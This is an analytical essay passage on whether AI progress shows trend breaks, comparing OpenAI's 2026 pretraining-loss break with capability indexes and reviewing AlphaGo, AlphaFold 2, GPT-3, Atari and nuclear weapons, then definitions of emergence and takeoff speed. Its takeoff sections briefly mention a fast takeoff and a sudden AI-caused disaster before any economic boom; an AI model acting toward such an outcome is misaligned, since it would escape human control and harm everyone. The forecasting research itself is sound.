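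Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration from only 13 models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the range at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The choice between a linear and an exponential scale matters little here. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by 2.2% a year before the break and 14.4% a year after it, which is still a 6.6-fold acceleration.

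A change in how models divide text into tokens could affect the result more. If a newer model divides the same passage into fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the average loss per token rises even when the model predicts the passage equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some progress and made the early part of the curve too flat. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its test text is small.

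Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three objections to using it as the basis for a limit:

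- Loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
- Developers can change the number through the way they set up training or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warns that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

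The points about limits concern policy, but the first two objections also affect anyone who uses loss to look for a discontinuity. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the scores for earlier models that Kaplan uses to support the first objection.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

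From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but also a lower (worse) index. An increasing change of scale preserves the ranking of models, so no such rescaling could turn one measure into the other. Loss and the index measure different things, so a break in one does not require a break in the other. These figures also limit the finding by Du and colleagues, because models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability once developers have added reinforcement learning.

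Even so, the size of the break in loss is puzzling. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that ratio, the old trend in loss would add about 8 points a year and the new one about 56. This estimate rests on only two models, but 56 points a year is nearly twice the fastest recent trend that dprkay mentions for Anthropic, 29 points a year. Over nine months, the difference between the old and new rates would be 36 points. Measurement error could not easily hide a difference that large, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a typical leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, is about 7 points wide. Yet METR found no break at that time in the Epoch index or in its own capability index.

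Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Capability tests usually allow this, but loss does not measure it. According to Techkoll, they think the balance between this ability and the one that loss measures has varied over time among OpenAI's models. The index could therefore rise steadily while the main source of progress switched between pretraining and longer reasoning. This requires gains from longer reasoning to have slowed at about the time pretraining improved, which may have happened if OpenAI moved staff and compute from reasoning to pretraining. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research.

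Reinforcement learning may also explain the earlier acceleration in time horizons. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that companies were quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning to the level of pretraining, a one-time increase. If so, the faster trend would end after moving progress forward by less than a year.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar explanation for the loss data. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and unused computing capacity almost at once. The numbers are compatible with this. Four years at the old rate and nine months at the new one add up to a fall of about 0.205. Spread evenly, that would be 0.043 a year, or about twice the old rate instead of seven times.

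Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only the slopes are comparable. The comparison supports gw's explanation for part of OpenAI's break, but Anthropic's acceleration suggests that catching up was not the only cause. If catching up was the main cause, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of improvements.

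## Surprises without a jump and jumps without surprise

OpenAI's pretraining loss broke from its trend in 2026 but the capability indexes did not, so whether there was a break that year depends on the metric. Surprise similarly depends on the forecaster. The table sorts five well-known events by surprise and by trend break, and names the forecaster and metric for each.

| | Trend break | No trend break |
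|---|---|---|
| Surprise | AlphaGo, 2016. Forecaster: Go programmers who expected a ten-year wait. Metric: playing strength | GPT-3, 2020. Forecaster: people who doubted that larger models would keep improving. Metric: perplexity |
| Little surprise | AlphaFold 2, 2020. Forecaster: Metaculus. Metric: score in a protein-structure contest. Nuclear weapons, 1945. Forecaster: scientists on the project. Metric: explosive energy per kilogram | Atari games, 2017. Forecaster: Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy. Metric: median score |

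Most of these placements are open to argument, and AlphaGo's is probably the most disputed.

### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none in October 2015. DeepMind announced the win in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the win over Fan as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away".

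That phrase is about what people expected. Yudkowsky nevertheless cited the paper at the time for the claim that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, which needs different evidence. Forecasts before the match with Lee also varied a good deal.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Superhuman play in about four years, from extending the trend |
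| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone | About ten more years |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | About a decade to beat the world champion, if programs kept gaining one rank a year |
| Early 2015 | Michael Bowling, who worked on poker programs | Superhuman play within five years |
| Before the January announcement | Metaculus | About 30% that a program would beat a top player in 2016 |
| After the announcement | Metaculus | About 90% on the same question |
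| 8 March 2016 | Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site | 65% that AlphaGo would beat Lee |

On the Metaculus question, the total surprise was 1.7 bits, of which 1.6 came with the announcement in January. The 30% forecast may already have reflected a hint of a breakthrough that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, gave before the question opened. Good Judgment Open's forecasters gave AlphaGo a 65% chance against Lee, so its win surprised them by only 0.6 bits. Yudkowsky later remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance in that match. When others found the 65% and a similar figure from Metaculus, he explained that he had meant only superforecasters, not everyone on the two sites.

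The best-known expressions of surprise came after the announcement. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM as saying that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon", and Victoria Krakovna as saying that many experts had not expected it within a decade. Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously and that the pessimists were a selective sample. Before the announcement, he had said publicly that Coulom's pessimism was unjustified.

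Extending the trend would not have given a clear answer. Yamashita and Bostrom both did this, three years apart, and their predicted dates differ by about nine years. Progress slowed after 2011, so a trend line drawn in 2014 was flatter than one drawn in 2011. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, gives some reasons for the uneven pace. Extra processing power did little to improve Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Programmers then adopted a search method that could use it, and in late 2014 they began to try deep neural networks.

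Those networks were already raising the trend when DeepMind made its announcement. A Facebook program had climbed two or three ranks in a few months, to 5 dan on a popular Go server, and a version of the program Zen had briefly reached 7 dan. If the best professionals are equivalent to 9 dan, as computer-go.info assumes, AlphaGo was two to four ranks ahead of these programs by the time it beat Lee. At Bostrom's rate of one rank a year, that is two to four years of progress. The estimate is rough because rating systems differ and ranks at the top may be further apart, but it is consistent with Brundage's judgement that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early. It is also well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

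AI Impacts does not seem to have measured AlphaGo's jump. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took over 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play in 2017. That is slow overall, but the estimate gives little information about how abrupt the final gains were.

Hardware accounts for some of the gap. In one event in November 2014 the programs ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan. Brundage pointed out that adding hardware alone took AlphaGo from an Elo rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly from amateur to professional strength. The Elo system converts a rating difference D into the ratio of the players' expected scores:

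ratio = 10^(D/400)

A player rated 800 points higher can therefore expect to score 100 points for every one the weaker player scores. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware produced only roughly linear growth in its rating, so gains of this size required an enormous increase in spending.

AlphaGo's method also contributed to its strength. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo, running on a single machine rather than the large cluster, won 99.8% of its games against other programs, which corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 Elo points. Its networks matched the best existing programs even without looking ahead. Brundage thought there had probably been some gain on equal hardware but could not say how much, because the rival programs ran on different machines.

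So the surprise came partly from a real jump of perhaps a few years, and partly from experts not allowing for a rich company taking up the problem. Facebook had one or two people on its program, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. According to Brundage, game-AI specialists had agreed at a meeting about a year earlier that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Anyone who took that possibility seriously should have given less weight to a trend set by small teams.

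Christiano explains AlphaGo in much the same way. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's view that too few people were interested in the field to fill in the intermediate steps. He expects far fewer such cases once AI attracts trillions of dollars. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objects to treating AlphaGo as a continuation of earlier progress, because the older search methods had stalled and pure versions of them still did not approach human champions in 2021. On that view, a line through the ratings hides how progress depended on somebody finding a new method.

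### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest held every two years. A score of 100 means a prediction perfectly matches the structure measured in the laboratory. From 2006 to 2016, the best median score in the hardest category was about 40 or lower. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87.

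Whether this was one jump or two depends on the baseline. A line through the 2016 and 2018 scores reaches about 78 in 2020, so AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of it. But AI Impacts still uses the old trend as the baseline after a single jump, and that trend was nearly flat, so a gain of 47 points equals an enormous number of years of progress at the old rate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls AlphaFold a discontinuous improvement without giving any scores. The scores support that description much better for the two programs together than for AlphaFold 2 alone.

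From early 2019, Metaculus forecasters gave more than an 80% chance to a breakthrough in protein folding by 2031, so a breakthrough in that period carries at most 0.3 bits of surprise. Its date was more surprising. If forecasters thought the chance was the same every year, 80% over twelve years means about 12.5% a year, or 22% by the time of the 2020 contest. A breakthrough by then carries 2.2 bits, which is a mild surprise, though many biologists found the result astonishing.

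This forecast is hard to use because AlphaFold 2 apparently did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the event the forecasters expected had not yet happened. We can still treat the 80% as a sign that they had something like AlphaFold 2 in mind and expected it to happen. Neither reading gives an exact surprisal for what DeepMind did.

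The forecast also began only after the first AlphaFold's strong result in 2018. That result may have already changed the forecasters' minds, leaving them less surprised in 2020. If so, they were expecting a recent break to continue rather than foreseeing one. A forecast from 2017 would be a fairer test of whether anyone foresaw the whole rise.

### GPT-3

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 impressed many people in 2020 by doing tasks that earlier models could not. Matthew Barnett argued that its perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, mostly continued the existing trend. Measured by perplexity, then, GPT-3 surprised people without breaking the trend.

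Gwern answered that the continued trend was exactly what had shocked people. Many had dismissed the idea that simply making models larger would keep working, and expected progress to slow. The clearest case of surprise being a false alarm is when a forecaster predicts a slowdown and then experiences progress at the old rate as a jump.

Gwern's other, more serious objection is that nobody can tell from a model's perplexity what it will be able to do. In Gwern's illustration, a model that scores 0.95 bits per character is a toy, one that scores 0.90 is still largely useless and one that scores 0.80 is useful, though the differences in score are small. On this account, GPT-3's abilities surprised people, and a smooth perplexity curve doesn't show that the abilities also improved smoothly.

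Yudkowsky complained that gradualists switch between the two, pointing to whichever line was smooth after the abilities had changed abruptly. Christiano replied that he would happily predict other things, such as revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and asked Yudkowsky to name a measure he cared about. This offer is reasonable, but it helps only with measures named beforehand. Forecasters answering a Metaculus question about the best Penn Treebank perplexity in 2019 expected too much progress, mostly because of how the question was worded, and in early 2020 forecasters generally expected models to become much larger. No comparable forecast seems to exist for what GPT-3 could do, so the famous surprise at it can't be measured in bits, and the case for calling it a false alarm holds only for perplexity.

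### An ordinary year for Atari

Quiet cases are harder to find because few people write about them. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) gives one. AI researchers used to test programs on about 50 old Atari games, scoring random play as 0% and a professional games tester's play as 100%. The best median score in 2016 was about 150%, or 250% if researchers tuned the program separately for each game. Early in 2017, Brundage extended the trend on a graph by eye. He gave an 80% chance that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year, and a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%.

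The result was 434%, which gives 0.3 bits of surprise on the wider range and 0.7 bits on the narrower one. It did not visibly depart from the line he had drawn.

As with AlphaGo, hardware complicates the result. The winning system, Ape-X, used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best system Brundage knew of that used resources comparable to those of 2016 scored 223%. If he had specified equal computing power, his 80% forecast would have failed, and he would have recorded 2.3 bits of surprise at how slow progress was. Marc Bellemare, one of the experts he consulted, thought the raw comparison partly measured how many computers researchers could get.

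Brundage's forecasts that year were only slightly better than answering 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.22 over all those that resolved. He did best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a general sense that a subfield was fashionable. He gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult Atari game, and it did not happen.

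### Nuclear weapons and what insiders knew

In 1940 the best explosive was less than twice as powerful as TNT by weight. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) reports that the best was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times by 1960. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* checks the estimate that the bomb came about 7,000 years early by using a linear trend and an exponential trend that omits the early gunpowder figure. Both still put the bomb more than 3,000 years early. No other case in the table has a break that remains under so many choices of trend line.

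The jump depends on the metric, because early nuclear weapons showed no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate. Including the factories and research raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not a finished bomb.

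Allied physicists had expected the jump for years. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in a secret memorandum that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. Before the first test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on how large the explosion would be. Their guesses ran from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 20,000. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, guessed only 300 tons. The bomb weighed about five tons, so even that yield would have made it about 60 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The scientists were unsure whether the bomb would work and how well, but almost any working bomb would have been far above the old trend.

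The betting pool recorded guesses, not probabilities, so nobody can calculate the insiders' surprisal. The public's expectations are even less certain, since no one surveyed them. Newspaper readers could have known about fission from 1939, but secrecy kept them from learning how far the work had got, and most were presumably astonished in August 1945.

The insiders could foresee a break because they were reasoning from physics. In an exchange with Christiano, Ngo and others that followed the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate, Rob Bensinger asks the group to imagine someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day allow bombs that can destroy cities. He thinks this person should work out the bombs' further effects from the physics as far as possible, and pay almost no attention to how boats and buildings had grown. Rohin Shah would start from how often past technologies had caused a comparable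 jump, perhaps one in twenty, and raise the estimate on learning that the physics was entirely new. They disagree about how much weight to give the historical record, but both would change the forecast based on knowledge of the mechanism. A forecaster with such knowledge can expect a break that no extrapolation would suggest, and so not be surprised when it happens.

Secrecy made the atomic bomb more surprising, but a fully public project would have broken the trend in explosive power just as badly. The first bomb exploded less than seven years after the discovery of fission. Grace calculates that even if explosive power had risen gradually over that time, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

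With software, secrecy can make a faster pace of progress look like a jump. Suppose that the best public rating in some game has been rising by 100 points a year. A company starts a project that gains 40 points a month and publishes nothing for ten months. Outsiders then see a step of 400 points, which AI Impacts' method would put 3.2 years ahead of the trend (400/100 − 10/12). Inside the company, progress was steady from month to month. The slope had changed to 480 points a year, and the delay in publishing made that change look like a jump in level. Outsiders would be correct that progress had sped up, and their only mistake would be about how suddenly it happened.

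This may describe part of AlphaGo's history. DeepMind kept the match against Fan secret for about three months, and outsiders saw nothing of the program's earlier progress. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether Go ability also jumped within DeepMind. If it did, AlphaGo is better evidence that abrupt progress is possible. If the program improved a little each week, much of the abruptness came from the timing of the announcement. Unlike a published record of matches, a series of dated internal test results would help to answer this.

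One participant in the takeoff debate argued that most technologies that seem to appear suddenly come from large private projects, which may put in 20 person-years of work before telling anyone. The participant also argued that this was becoming rarer, which doesn't fit well with the events of 2025 and 2026, when the Olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof both came from models that the public had not seen.

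### False alarms and misses

Forecasters who underrate a trend can be surprised when it merely continues, which makes their surprise a false alarm, as with GPT-3's perplexity. A real break may not surprise people who understand the mechanism or have private results, as was the case for the people who built nuclear weapons. The surprise of the best-informed forecasters, taken alone, may therefore be the least useful for detecting breaks.

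Hand-picked examples cannot establish how often each failure happens. An invented set of 1,000 AI results shows why.

| | Trend break | No trend break |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 15 | 49 |
| No surprise | 5 | 931 |

Here forecasters are not surprised by 5 of the 20 breaks, a miss rate of 25%, and are surprised by 49 of the 980 results without a break, a false alarm rate of 5%. Because breaks are so rare, 49 of the 64 surprises, or 77%, are false alarms. Someone who picked one example from each cell would get 50% for all three rates. Adding a few more famous cases would not help, since the rates would still depend on which cases the person picked.

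Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember AlphaGo partly because it surprised them, and few remember the 931 results in the last cell. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records a steady rise in chess ratings, but almost nobody cites it as evidence about surprise. The two sides in the takeoff debate also chose their own examples. Yudkowsky preferred AlphaGo, AlphaFold and nuclear weapons, and Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and economic growth. Even AI Impacts sought out likely discontinuities, so its collection has too few ordinary trends for comparison.

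Estimating the error rate fairly would require a list of questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, with a probability and a trend line recorded for each. Forecasting tournaments already supply the questions and probabilities, but their organisers rarely record a trend line for every question.

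## Whether a discontinuity can be defined without a forecaster

Even if tournament organisers recorded a trend line for every question, somebody would have to choose the data, the starting date and the curve. This suggests an argument that every discontinuity is relative to a forecaster's expectations. Calling a change abrupt compares it with what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe, so the comparison needs a model. Choosing a model expresses an expectation, so a researcher who draws a trend line is also making a forecast, but without giving probabilities.

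If the argument is sound, people who disagree about whether AI has jumped can only argue about whose expectations should count.

### Testing the argument

Most claims of abruptness depend on what would otherwise have happened, but some don't. Suppose the record on a benchmark has risen 30 times, once by 12 points and otherwise by one to three. The list alone shows that the largest rise was at least four times as big as any other. A discontinuity in the mathematical sense can also be defined without guessing what else might have happened. Still, people who say that AI progress was abrupt usually mean that it left the course it was on, so most of the claims that matter do depend on such a guess.

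The comparison needs a model, but the model can be as simple as a straight line through two points. That is enough to calculate how many years early a record came, but not to calculate a surprisal, because the line contains no probabilities.

The weakest premise is that choosing a model expresses an expectation, because people often calculate with models they don't believe. An engineer may work out how far a ball would fly without air to see how much difference the air makes. AI Impacts measured the second transatlantic telegraph cable against a rate of progress that hardly anyone who followed telegraphy would have predicted.

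The main reply to the argument is that a measure can be relative to a stated baseline without being relative to a person. Velocity is the standard example. If a passenger walks forward on a train going 100 km/h, their velocity might be 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither figure depends on what anyone thinks. Similarly, AI Impacts' figure for the first non-stop transatlantic flight is relative to a linear trend in ship speeds, and anyone with the data can check it.

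The comparison with velocity is imperfect because some baselines are plainly bad, whereas all steadily moving frames of reference are equally good in physics. If the baseline is a flat line, for example, any progress counts as a departure from it. Researchers who defend a baseline as reasonable usually argue that it would have predicted well, which relies on expectations. Expectations therefore help to decide which baselines are worth using, but it does not follow that a departure from a given baseline exists only for a forecaster.

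Sometimes the choice of trend line hardly matters. The atomic bomb was far ahead of every trend line that AI Impacts tried, so people who disagree about which one is right can still agree that there was a jump.

### A perfect predictor on a staircase

Discontinuities and forecaster surprise can each occur without the other. Suppose a staircase has steps 30 centimetres deep and 20 centimetres high, and a perfect predictor knows its plan. The predictor gives a probability of 100% to the correct height at each point before measuring it, so the surprisal is always zero even though the steps exist. Someone who has been told that the floor is level will be surprised by a gentle ramp, even though it has no steps.

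A defender of the argument could point out that the predictor recognises a step only by comparing it with the flat part before it, but that flat part is a feature of the staircase, not of the predictor's beliefs. The spacing of the measurements does affect whether someone finds steps. Someone who measures the height every three metres will find that it rises by two metres each time, and may conclude that the staircase is a ramp. But two people who measure at the same points will find the same steps, whatever they expected.

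### A smooth forecast of an abrupt change

Forecasts can also look gradual when the forecaster is certain of a jump. Suppose a score is now 0 and will jump to 100 during one of the next ten years, with each year equally likely. The average of the possible scores rises in a straight line, to 10 after one year, 20 after two and so on, but every possible history is flat except for a single jump of 100 points. A participant in the exchange that followed the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate pointed out that a smooth expected path does not imply a smooth actual path.

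The same example shows how poorly surprise measures the size of a jump.

| Year of the leap | Surprisal under the original forecast | Surprisal under the forecast at the start of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 5 | 3.3 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 9 | 3.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

The leap is 100 points in every row. By the start of the tenth year, the forecaster knows the leap must come that year, so there is no last-minute surprise.

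In that exchange, Christiano said he expected actual performance to grow relatively continuously and predictably. He also gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, so an average over the futures he thought possible would be smoother than many of them. A tournament that asks only for expected scores can't distinguish a forecaster who expects steady gains from one who expects a leap at an unknown date. It could by asking for the probability that the score will rise by more than a certain amount in at least one year. In the example, the chance of a rise of more than 50 points in some year is 100%, although the average never rises by more than 10 in a year.

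### The older dispute about emergence

Philosophers had a similar argument about emergence, the appearance of properties in a whole that its parts lack. Some held that the liquidity of water was emergent because nobody could have predicted it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim replied that it makes no sense to call something unpredictable without stating which theory the prediction may use. For example, a current flows when copper and zinc are connected by a wire and dipped in sulphuric acid, but a theory predicts this only if it includes the laws of batteries.

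On their definition, a characteristic W of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a division of the object into parts, and a class G of attributes. It is emergent if it can't be deduced from T and a description of the parts in terms of G. The division into parts matters because the volume of a wall is the sum of the volumes of its bricks, but not of its molecules. A characteristic that is emergent under current theories may not be emergent under later ones.

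Hempel and Oppenheim also rejected the idea that some things are unpredictable until somebody has seen them. Their examples were the atomic bomb and germanium. Mendeleev predicted germanium and several of its properties in 1871 from patterns among the known elements, and chemists discovered it in 1886.

This definition doesn't refer to any person. Whether W follows from a theory is a matter of logic, and Hempel and Oppenheim distinguished it from the psychological question of whether anyone expected W. One can define a discontinuity in the same way, relative to a metric, a set of earlier data, a rule for extending the data and a threshold. A new record is a discontinuity if it exceeds the value that the rule gives by more than the threshold. Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities in language models in roughly this form, because their definition refers to what one could extrapolate from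 smaller models. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers use Wei and colleagues' definition most.

### Emergence as surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated creatures and robots, have tried the opposite approach and made surprise part of the definition. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for intelligence. It has three conditions:

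- Design: someone has built the system by describing how its components interact locally.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a different language.
- Surprise: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One system that passes the test is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells. It turns left on a black cell and right on a white one, and switches the cell's colour each time. Over tens of thousands of moves it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. A wall-following robot fails the test, because an observer who knows that it avoids obstacles and seeks walls can easily predict its behaviour. That behaviour had counted as emergent under another researcher's definition, which required only a new category to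 describe it.

In 1987, a program with three simple steering rules produced lifelike flocks of simulated birds. Ronald and colleagues regard it as a clear example of emergence at the time, but think it may no longer qualify because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. The program could lose that status without changing at all. If surprise defined discontinuity, AlphaGo's jump would likewise stop counting as one once people were used to it.

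Ronald and Sipper (2001) reduce this problem by asking how hard it is for the observer to get over the surprise, because people are easily surprised at first. That distinguishes a magic trick from a real puzzle, but the answer still depends on the observer's skill. *Definability in the Real Universe* (2011) concludes that the observer should judge by set rules. That would make the test more consistent, but the observer's actual feelings would matter less.

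Other accounts define emergence without reference to surprise. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) quotes an account of "weak" emergence, where a pattern follows from a system's rules but nobody can derive it without simulating them. On that account, the pattern arises from the rules "whether or not we know anything about this". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, say that emergence requires a new and simpler description that still predicts the system's behaviour, but doesn't require an ability to be unexpected or sudden. For example, engineers can describe a fluid by its bulk properties without tracking molecules, even if nothing changes abruptly. This definition is more useful for understanding how a system works, but it can't show whether progress was sudden.

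Those who think the definition needs an observer reply that "unexpected" presupposes something or someone able to judge, as *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) points out. The judge need not be a person. *A synthesis and a practical approach to complex systems* describes emergence relative to a model, and the observer can itself be a formal model. Such an observer has expectations only in the sense that it produces predictions, which a trend line also does.

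### The order of events

Some definitions need no predictions because they depend only on what happened and in what order. The best known is Christiano's, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes alongside several rivals. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

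Suppose output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in four successive years and then by 100% in the fifth. After the first four years, output is 2.4 times its starting level, so the takeoff is slow. If output had instead grown by 3%, 3%, 5% and 10% before the same 100% increase, it would have reached only 1.2 times its starting level after four years, and the takeoff would be fast. Takeoffs can be classified this way from economic statistics alone, without any forecasts.

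Expectations did influence the choice of threshold. Christiano had meant it to be faster than anything in history. When a reader pointed out two apparent precedents in one data set, from around the agricultural revolution, he doubted the data but accepted that the threshold would not look so unprecedented. Such precedents affect only how remarkable a fast takeoff would be, not whether a given history contains one.

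Christiano's test can't distinguish a sudden disaster that comes before any economic boom from a future in which AI never speeds up growth enough for world output to double in a year. Yudkowsky expected the first, with world GDP staying on trend until the world suddenly ended. Output would then never double in a year, so the test would not count even an event this abrupt as a fast takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls the second possibility "no takeoff".

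An economic recovery could also produce a false result. If a war halved world output and rebuilding restored it within four years, that would count as a four-year doubling. If an AI boom thirty years later then doubled output in a single year, with no earlier acceleration, the takeoff would still count as slow.

Nick Bostrom defines takeoff speed by how long an AI takes to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. This definition also needs no forecaster, but somebody has to decide when AI reached human level. Tobias Baumann objects that AI will probably surpass people in some areas well before others. He would rather measure how quickly autonomous AI's share of the economy rises.

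### A change in what produces progress

A discontinuity could instead be defined as a change in the process behind progress, such as the adoption of a new method. Historians can date the first use of neural networks in Go programs without asking whether the results surprised anyone.

A discontinuity is hard to define when a new method starts out worse than the old one. Suppose the old method scores 60 and improves by 5 points a year, while the new one scores 20 and improves by 20 points a year. The new method takes the lead after two years and eight months, when both score about 73. The best score never jumps, but from then on it rises four times as fast. The trend breaks only at that point, even though the process changed when the new method appeared. Christiano thinks most new technologies follow this pattern, and that in important fields people usually start to invest well before the new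 method overtakes the old one.

A series of new methods can keep a trend steady. One participant in the takeoff debate recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, as a succession of separate S-shaped curves, each from a different technique. Moore's law would contain many discontinuities if they were defined as changes of method, but none if they were defined as departures from the trend line. Conversely, a company may produce a large jump in performance by spending a hundred times as much on an old method.

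It is also unclear how different a method has to be before it counts as new. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a new kind of machine, but also a further step in a history of flight that included balloons and airships. The same participant who distinguished expected from actual smoothness raised this difficulty against Christiano's view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. Heavier-than-air flight was arguably an uncrowded field and flight in general was not, so whether Christiano's view implies smooth progress depends on which of the two is treated as the field.

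Researchers may be able to draw the boundary more precisely inside a neural network. Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who studied how a network's error rises and then falls as the network gets larger. When the error peaks, the statistical pattern of the network's weights (the numbers it learns in training) changes from one mathematical form to another. This change can be measured, and it happens whether or not anyone expects it. But it occurs inside one kind of network, and nobody has shown that similar changes underlie the jumps people report in AI progress.

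### An ideal forecaster

Forecasters are often surprised because they haven't looked up the trend or updated an old estimate. An ideal forecaster would have all the public evidence and reason from it perfectly. Its surprise would not come from carelessness, so it might seem an objective baseline.

But evidence alone doesn't determine a probability. Suppose five successive models each improve a score by less than 10 points, and we want the probability that the next will improve it by at least 10. Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases without such a gain. Another standard rule, based on the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5/(n + 1). With n = 5 these are 1/7 and 1/12, so a gain of at least 10 points would carry 2.8 bits of surprise under the first rule and 3.6 under the second.

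In this case, more evidence does not bring the estimates together as it usually does. After 500 models without a large gain, the probabilities are 1/502 and 1/1,002. One is still about twice the other, and the difference in surprisal has grown from 0.8 bits to almost exactly 1. Two ideal forecasters with the same evidence can therefore disagree indefinitely about an event that has never happened.

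Secrecy is the hard case for this candidate. An ideal forecaster with only the public evidence would have been surprised by the atomic bomb in 1945. With the project's secret reports as well, it would have been much less surprised. The more private evidence it has, the more it resembles the predictor on the staircase, which nothing surprises. People can also dispute where to draw the line between public and private evidence. Hassabis's remark that a Millennium problem was close to a solution was public, and OpenAI's test scores for its new model were not, but the rumour that reached OpenAI's staff in September 2026 is harder to classify.

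Nobody can calculate an ideal forecaster's probability, so the idea is mainly useful for deciding which surprises to discount. For example, experts predicted in 2022 that AI would win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. An ideal forecaster would not have shared their surprise.

### A fixed trend rule

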